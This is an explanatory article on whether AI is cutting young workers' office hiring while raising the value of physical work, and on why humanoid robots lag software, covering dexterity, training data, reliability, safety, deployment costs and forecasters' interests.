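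The Bureau projects that more than a third of new jobs over the next decade will be in health and social care, including 625,400 in services for elderly and disabled people, the most of any industry. If it is right, the typical new in-person job will be in a client's home or a clinic, and will exist because the population is ageing.

The Bureau's forecasts are only loosely related to AI exposure. Anthropic compared its exposure measure with the Bureau's previous forecasts, for 2024 to 2034, and found that each extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth. At that rate, employment of programmers would grow only 4.5 points less over ten years than employment of cooks. Anthropic also notes that the government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have been barely more accurate than simply extending past trends.

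In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in shrinking occupations may have to change occupation within a decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. They expect much of the growth in better-paid jobs to come from health care, construction and management. Only about one in seven of those who have to move could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

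### Causes other than AI

Higher interest rates probably started the decline in office hiring. Vacancies in one white-collar sector peaked in March 2022, the month the Federal Reserve began raising rates and eight months before ChatGPT came out. They had fallen by 1.4 million, to 1.0 million, by the time of an analysis reported by Quartz. But the gap for young workers in exposed jobs kept widening through mid-2026, well after rates had peaked, so higher rates can't fully explain the decline.

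The over-hiring explanation has a similar weakness. When companies shed surplus staff, employment should return to about where it would have been without the hiring spree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that by November 2022 the employment of young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level relative to others, and it has fallen further since. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs are also a shortfall against the pre-pandemic trend, although companies that hired far too many people may then have cut too many jobs.

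Ageing explains much of the growth in care and hardly any of the decline in office work. Axios mentions reports that a huge drop in immigration has slowed American job growth, but it dates the drop to the past year or so, too late to explain what happened in 2023 and 2024. Lower immigration does make the low unemployment rate less reassuring, because when fewer workers are available, unemployment can stay low even if companies hire very few people. The Federal Reserve estimates that the economy needs fewer than 10,000 new jobs a month in 2026 to keep unemployment steady, according to 4 Corner Resources.

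AI creates physical jobs through data centre construction, a different mechanism from the one Kording and Marinescu describe. An electrician who wires a data centre gains from spending on AI equipment, whether or not AI ever does useful desk work. The Bureau expects utilities to be the fastest-growing sector, at 9.8%, partly because of AI's demand for electricity, though this growth would add only 58,800 jobs. It expects companies that provide computing infrastructure and data processing to add another 120,400. This demand for workers could disappear if investors lose confidence. The French statistics office, Insee (2026), warns that a sharp correction in AI investment would hit American economic activity hard.

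### Which figures would tell them apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern in vacancies and pay:

| Cause | Office vacancies | Vacancies in physical work | Pay in physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck: AI makes desk work cheap | Fall while office output grows | Rise most where planning was a large part of the cost, as in building | Rises faster than desk pay, and jobs grow too |
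| Ageing | Little change | Rise in care | Depends on public budgets |
| High interest rates | Fall, then recover as rates fall | Fall in building as well | Weak in building |
| Over-hiring in the pandemic | Fall, then settle near the old trend | Little change | Little change |
| Lower immigration | Little change | Rise where many immigrants worked | Rises, but jobs don't grow |
| Data-centre construction | Little change | Rise in a few trades, near the sites | Rises in those trades only |

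Strong wage growth in construction fits the bottleneck explanation, but lower immigration or demand from data centres would explain it equally well. Employment figures would help to separate these explanations. The number of builders will rise if their pay is rising because AI has made desk work cheap, but it will fall, probably along with the amount of building, if pay is rising because fewer immigrants are available.

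Comparing locations would show whether electricians' gains come from cheaper desk work or from data centre construction. Electricians in a town with no data centre within driving distance should gain if cheaper desk work is the cause, but gain little if the construction boom is.

An even better test would compare two kinds of work within the same trade. Cheaper desk work should increase demand for plumbers to fit kitchens more than to mend burst pipes, while a shortage of plumbers would raise the price of both. Vacancy figures for all plumbers would not show this difference, but the records of a large home-services company could.

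On the evidence so far, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people into some American office jobs, though nobody has measured the size of the effect well. There is much less evidence that AI is also raising the value of physical work. Office pay hasn't fallen behind pay for physical work, and most of the expected growth in in-person work is in care, which population ageing is enough to explain. European manufacturing and service firms that use AI heavily expect to add more staff than others do, but the Banque de France (2026) finds no clear pattern in construction, the industry where the effect Kording and Marinescu predict should appear first.

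## Why robots are expected to lag behind software

Cheap desk work can raise the pay of builders and home aides only while no machine can do the physical part of their jobs for less. Many roboticists expect it will be years before machines can. Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, still holds for chores. No robot on sale can reliably make a bed, even though AI can now solve olympiad mathematics problems.

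### Fifteen chores

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 chores for robots, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, in General Robots. A competition in Beijing where robots kickboxed had disappointed him, because he thought people mainly want robots to do chores. His list includes opening a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and peeling an orange. Robots could take ten times as long as he did, but they had to work by themselves, and the video had to be uncut and at normal speed.

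Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or 18 months, according to an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Three and a half months after he published the list, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed its robots doing 10 of the tasks. (Scientific American counts 11 because it includes an orange that a robot peeled with a metal tool, which broke the rules.)

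Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

To teach a task, engineers repeatedly steered a robot through it by remote control, and an AI model learned to copy the movements. The sock task took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of recording. The model had already learned from many other robot tasks. An ordinary vision and language model trained on the same recordings failed every task.

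The result is impressive as research, but a cleaner who failed at half their chores would soon lose their job. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. By early September nobody had announced a solution to any of them, according to Understanding AI.

### Hands and touch

A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands bend in as many as 27 ways, but none combines that flexibility with a human hand's sensitivity, strength and durability, according to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). Companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one robotic fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use.

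Motors are another obstacle. Most of the muscle that moves people's fingers is in the forearm and pulls the fingers with tendons. A robot that moved each finger joint directly would need a tiny, strong motor in every knuckle, and those motors don't exist, Erik Nieves, head of Plus One Robotics, says in Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job*. Engineers can copy tendons with cables, but Holson worked on such a hand in 2008 and found it very hard to control. Most robots still use a gripper with two flat fingers, a design from the 1960s.

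In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that touch matters more than most robot makers assume. He describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long, though she could still see them. Brooks concludes that robots can't learn to use their hands well by watching videos, because videos don't record touch.

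Physical Intelligence's results weaken that argument. Its robots turned a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors, which Holson had thought impossible. The model uses cameras near the fingers to estimate how hard a robot is pressing from how much the rubber fingertips and the bread squash. This works only where a camera can see, so a plumber feeling for a nut behind a basin, or a nurse feeling for a vein, has to rely on touch.

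### Things that change shape

Dancing is easier for a robot than clearing a table because "the floor doesn't do anything," as Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each react differently when picked up, and the robot has to predict how.

Cloth is especially hard for robots to handle. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to hold it, and that a small slip can leave it in a heap. A welding robot in a car factory avoids these problems because every car body is rigid and arrives in the same position. A person who needs help getting dressed, by contrast, is soft, moves unpredictably and may be in pain.

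### Too few examples

Language models learned from the enormous amount of text people had already put online. But people rarely write down everyday physical skills, such as how hard to press when scrubbing a greasy pan, because almost everyone knows them and few could explain them.

Robot companies therefore have to create their own examples, and each method has a drawback. Operating a robot by remote control records exactly what it should do, but an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't show forces, and exact movements are hard to reconstruct from a flat picture. Robots can practise thousands of times faster in a computer simulation, but the simulation doesn't exactly match details such as real friction and soft materials, as Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* explains.

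Training in simulation works much better for walking than for handling objects, which helps explain why robots' legs have improved faster than their hands. Most modern humanoid robots walk using learned controllers instead of hand-written rules. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, credits simulation for part of this progress.

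### Unfamiliar rooms

A robot that can fold one shirt on one table may fail with a different shirt or in different light. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalising to such changes as the biggest challenge in robotics. Holson estimates that each step towards more general skills takes about ten times as much data.

In May 2026, a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot made by the company Galbot work in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, taking boxes off a shelf and dropping them into a chute for delivery workers. The robot took around 40 seconds per item, or about 90 items an hour. Galbot says its newer robots are twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse stocked a new product, the company had to train the robot to pick it up, which it says takes five minutes, whereas a new human employee could read the label.

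Most humanoid robots at work today do a narrow range of jobs in which the objects vary too much for ordinary automation but not too much for current AI.

The best evidence that robots are learning to cope with unfamiliar places came in September 2026. Figure, a California company, rented 30 homes near San Francisco that its robots had never entered and had the robots tidy up toys, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to the Chinese outlet 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version of the robots' AI model that hadn't first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026).

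To pass, a robot had to finish the whole task without a person intervening for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. However, the model had been trained on the same three chores elsewhere, so the test measured how well it handled new rooms and objects, not new chores. Figure also designed and ran the test itself.

The robotics company Figure says it now collects about 35 minutes of new recordings of human activity every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. If robots lag mainly for lack of data, collection on this scale could narrow the gap with software quickly.

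### Long jobs and rare mistakes

Most chores in these tests last a few minutes, while fitting a kitchen takes days. A robot doing a long job has to remember what it has already done, but its sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far too much to keep in a model's working memory. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of a job by turning what it has seen into text, according to Understanding AI.

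Small failure rates also add up. If one failed step ruins the job, the chance of finishing is the success rate of a single step multiplied by itself once for every step:

| Success rate of each step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | under 1% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Real robots can do better than this because they can sometimes notice a mistake and try again. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as a dropped glass or a hole drilled in the wrong place. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability would make 100 mistakes a day. In a factory those mistakes could be expensive, and in a hospital they could kill someone.

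Companies can use people where robots fall short. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer that uses its models to pack orders as saying that success rates and speed have improved with each new version. The customer still employs a team that steps in remotely when a robot gets stuck.

### Heat, falls and people nearby

Two-legged robots use their motors constantly, even to stand still, so the motors get hot. The G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it has to stop for ten minutes, according to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis. It therefore works 33% to 60% of the time. Unitree builds cheap robots, so more expensive ones may do better. Batteries also limit how long a robot can work, although the Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTECH, can change its own battery. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor avoids both problems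 because it has no legs and plugs into the mains.

A two-legged robot falls over if its motors stop. Agility Robotics once found that several of its robots collapsed whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg bent slightly with use, and after thousands of steps, crouching began to disconnect a cable. Laboratory demonstrations are too short to reveal this kind of fault.

A robot that stumbles but stays powered can be just as dangerous, because it throws out a metal leg at high speed to catch itself. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so videos of people standing next to small humanoids are weak evidence that full-sized ones are safe. He advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized robot while it is walking.

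Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures away from people, but plans to use them outside the enclosures once they can slow down or stop when someone comes near. 1X has built its home robot, NEO, to be light and flexible so that a fall does less harm, but it won't let families with young children join its first home trials. Wheels would prevent most falls, but a wheeled robot can't climb stairs.

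A robot carrying boxes could stop whenever a person came close, but one doing a home aide's job could not, because it would have to lift and wash people.

### What a working robot costs

Historically, a robot's purchase price has been well under half the cost of putting it to work, according to Understanding AI. The rest goes to things like adapting the workplace, training the robot and fixing its mistakes.

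Agility's largest order suggests that a humanoid robot rents for roughly $100,000 a year. One customer, which has financial ties to Agility, has agreed to rent 1,000 robots for three years for more than $300 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). At that price, a robot would cost $50 an hour if it worked one shift of 2,000 hours a year, and $25 an hour if it worked two. The median American worker earns $24.51 an hour. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, its cost for the same output would double.

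In *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, Rojas (2026) compares an industry projection that a robot will cost $2 an hour with a figure from a public filing of about $51 an hour for a single shift. The projection covers only operating costs. Robots will get cheaper as factories make more of them, but a company choosing between a robot and a worker today faces a cost much closer to $51.

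GXO, a logistics company with 150,000 employees, has used Agility's robots for longer than almost any other company. The robots have moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at its warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, which is about 190 a day for the whole site if they worked every weekday for two years. Neither company has published how many hours the robots worked. Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, says the company's humanoids haven't paid for themselves yet.

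GXO still wants more humanoid robots. It has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, starting in late 2027, if they meet productivity and safety targets. In tests of warehouse tasks, Apollo reached 96% of a person's productivity, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Even the full 1,000 would equal less than 1% of GXO's current workforce.

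Shipment figures overstate how many robots are working. More than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, but theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 are doing real work.

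### The example of self-driving cars

Ten years ago, self-driving cars seemed about as close as household robots seem now. Several people with first-hand knowledge of the technology made forecasts that Understanding AI compares with what happened:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015: Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving project, says his team is committed to making sure his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Most teenagers still learn to drive |
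| 2016: Ford says it will mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021 | Nobody can buy a fully self-driving car |
| 2016: Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expects self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years, and car ownership to go the way of the DVD by 2025 | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, carries passengers in 11 cities |

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas where they operate, and some passengers pay extra to ride without a driver. But the company has had to handle an enormous number of rare situations, face legal opposition, and buy and maintain a fleet. Holson notes that Waymo's cars were on the roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

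The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think that teaching robots to handle objects now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. If they are right, and robots improve as fast as self-driving cars did, robots will reach Waymo's current position in about 2037. They would then do some jobs well in some places, but people would still do most of the work.

Robots could take either less or more time to develop than self-driving cars. A robot that drops a plate is less dangerous than a car that misses a red light, so companies may be able to release robots earlier. Robot makers also have much better AI than self-driving car companies had in 2015. But a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake on roads that follow common rules, while a household robot has to handle thousands of different objects in homes not designed for robots.

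### Reasons to expect faster progress

Robots have improved faster than many experts expected. At the Beijing games in 2025, the fastest humanoid took 21.5 seconds to run 100 metres. A year later the winner took 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). The winner and several other runners then crashed into a padded barrier, and staff had to put out fires.

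A robot's speed on a flat track is weak evidence of its ability to do useful work. At the same games, robots had trouble with practical tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). But one robot played tennis against a person and had to react to shots it couldn't predict, as Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports.

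New AI models could remove much of the work of training robots. On August 20, 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that can do a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI soon announced one that learns tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. If these models work reliably outside the laboratory, warehouse workers could show a robot a new job once instead of recording hundreds of examples. But a robot that finished the job only half the time would still need somebody standing by, even if it had learned from one video.

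Some companies have promised to put robots in homes by the end of 2026. The home robot NEO is already on sale for $20,000, but a person wearing a virtual reality headset controls it, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) praises NEO's water-resistant, touch-sensitive hands but says the robot still needs software that can do everyday chores reliably.

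AI may also speed up robotics research, as a critic of Kording and Marinescu suggested. General-purpose AI models are already surprisingly good at controlling robots, according to Rachman and colleagues. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects that the companies building such models will solve the problem of planning long jobs.

Better AI would help most with software problems, such as coping with unfamiliar objects and recovering from mistakes. It could also design better motors and hands, but engineers would still have to build them, run them until they broke and persuade regulators they were safe. With enough money, a company could test thousands of robots at once and find rare faults in weeks instead of years. So faster AI research would probably shorten the delay considerably, though by less than in a field where all the work happens on computers.

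### Forecasts and the people who make them

Most people who forecast the arrival of useful robots have something to gain from the answer:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | March 2025 | General-purpose humanoids in less than five years | Nvidia sells chips for AI |
| Rodney Brooks | September 2025 | More than ten years before humanoids with even minimal dexterity are profitable | His company sells wheeled warehouse robots |
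| Benjie Holson | 2026 | Home robots at least six years away | Worked at Brooks's company when he wrote his list, and now works at OpenAI |
| Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind | Reported November 2026 | Robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years | Google DeepMind develops AI for robots |
| François Candelon and Pierre Asséo | November 2026 | General-purpose help at home in 10 to 15 years | Both work in investment, and Asséo helps sell AGIBOT robots in Europe |
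| Patrick Kelleher, GXO | Reported November 2026 | GXO's humanoids will pay for themselves in a couple of years | GXO uses the robots and has told investors to expect growth |

Axios also cites Wall Street analysts who expect humanoids to bring in between $5 trillion and $10 trillion by 2050. Their firms make money when people invest, and a forecast that far ahead is almost impossible to check.

The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of work. Kelleher expects robots that mostly carry crates to become profitable. Carrying crates takes very little dexterity, so Brooks could also be right that profitable robots with real dexterity are more than ten years away. Candelon and Asséo, who have a financial interest in robots selling soon, still give a longer estimate for home robots than Tan does.

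Holson and Tan have both shortened their forecasts. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. Tan says that three years ago he would have answered "probably not in my lifetime," and two years ago he would have said ten years. They changed their minds because of real results, so they may be right. But the self-driving forecasts of 2015 and 2016 also followed several years of real progress, and the forecasters underestimated how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a dependable product.

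Kelleher's forecast deserves more weight than most because GXO loses money if it rents robots that don't work. Some warehouse robots will probably pay for themselves before 2030. Robots probably won't be able to do most of a cleaner's or home aide's job without help before the mid-2030s, unless AI greatly speeds up robotics research.

### From the factory to the home

Robots will probably reach predictable workplaces first. Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, written with Candelon, describes four settings in the order they expect robots to master them:

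| Workplace | What makes it easy or hard | Robots there now | Asséo and Candelon's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Fixed layout and repeated movements | About 5 million industrial robots, most doing a single task | Handling parts on assembly lines within 3 years |
| Warehouse | Orderly, but busier and with changing stock | Machines that move shelves and pallets, and a few humanoids | No separate date |
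| Shops and hospitals | Mapped, but open to the public | Mostly cleaning and inspection | Restocking shelves and serving customers within 5 years |
| Home | No two alike, with objects in unexpected places | Vacuum cleaners and a few humanoids | General-purpose help in 10 to 15 years |

Factories can also simplify a task until a robot can do it. Sewing robots made by the Chinese company Aitu separate pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate and should pay for themselves in about 18 months, according to Nexithon Technologies. Cloth is one of the hardest materials for robots to handle, but the factory decides which pieces arrive and how they are stacked. A robot sorting a family's laundry would have to handle whatever clothes are in the pile, however they are lying.

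Among physical workers, this order puts factory and warehouse staff at risk first. Shelf stackers and some hospital porters could follow, while plumbers who repair old houses and home aides should be protected longest. Construction workers may also keep their jobs for a long time because building sites change every day, though prefabrication could weaken that protection by moving some of the work into factories.

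Human-controlled robots could reach homes well before autonomous ones. If an operator with a headset can guide a robot through somebody's laundry, they could do so from another country. Home cleaners and aides could then face competition from lower-paid workers abroad, as call-centre staff already do.
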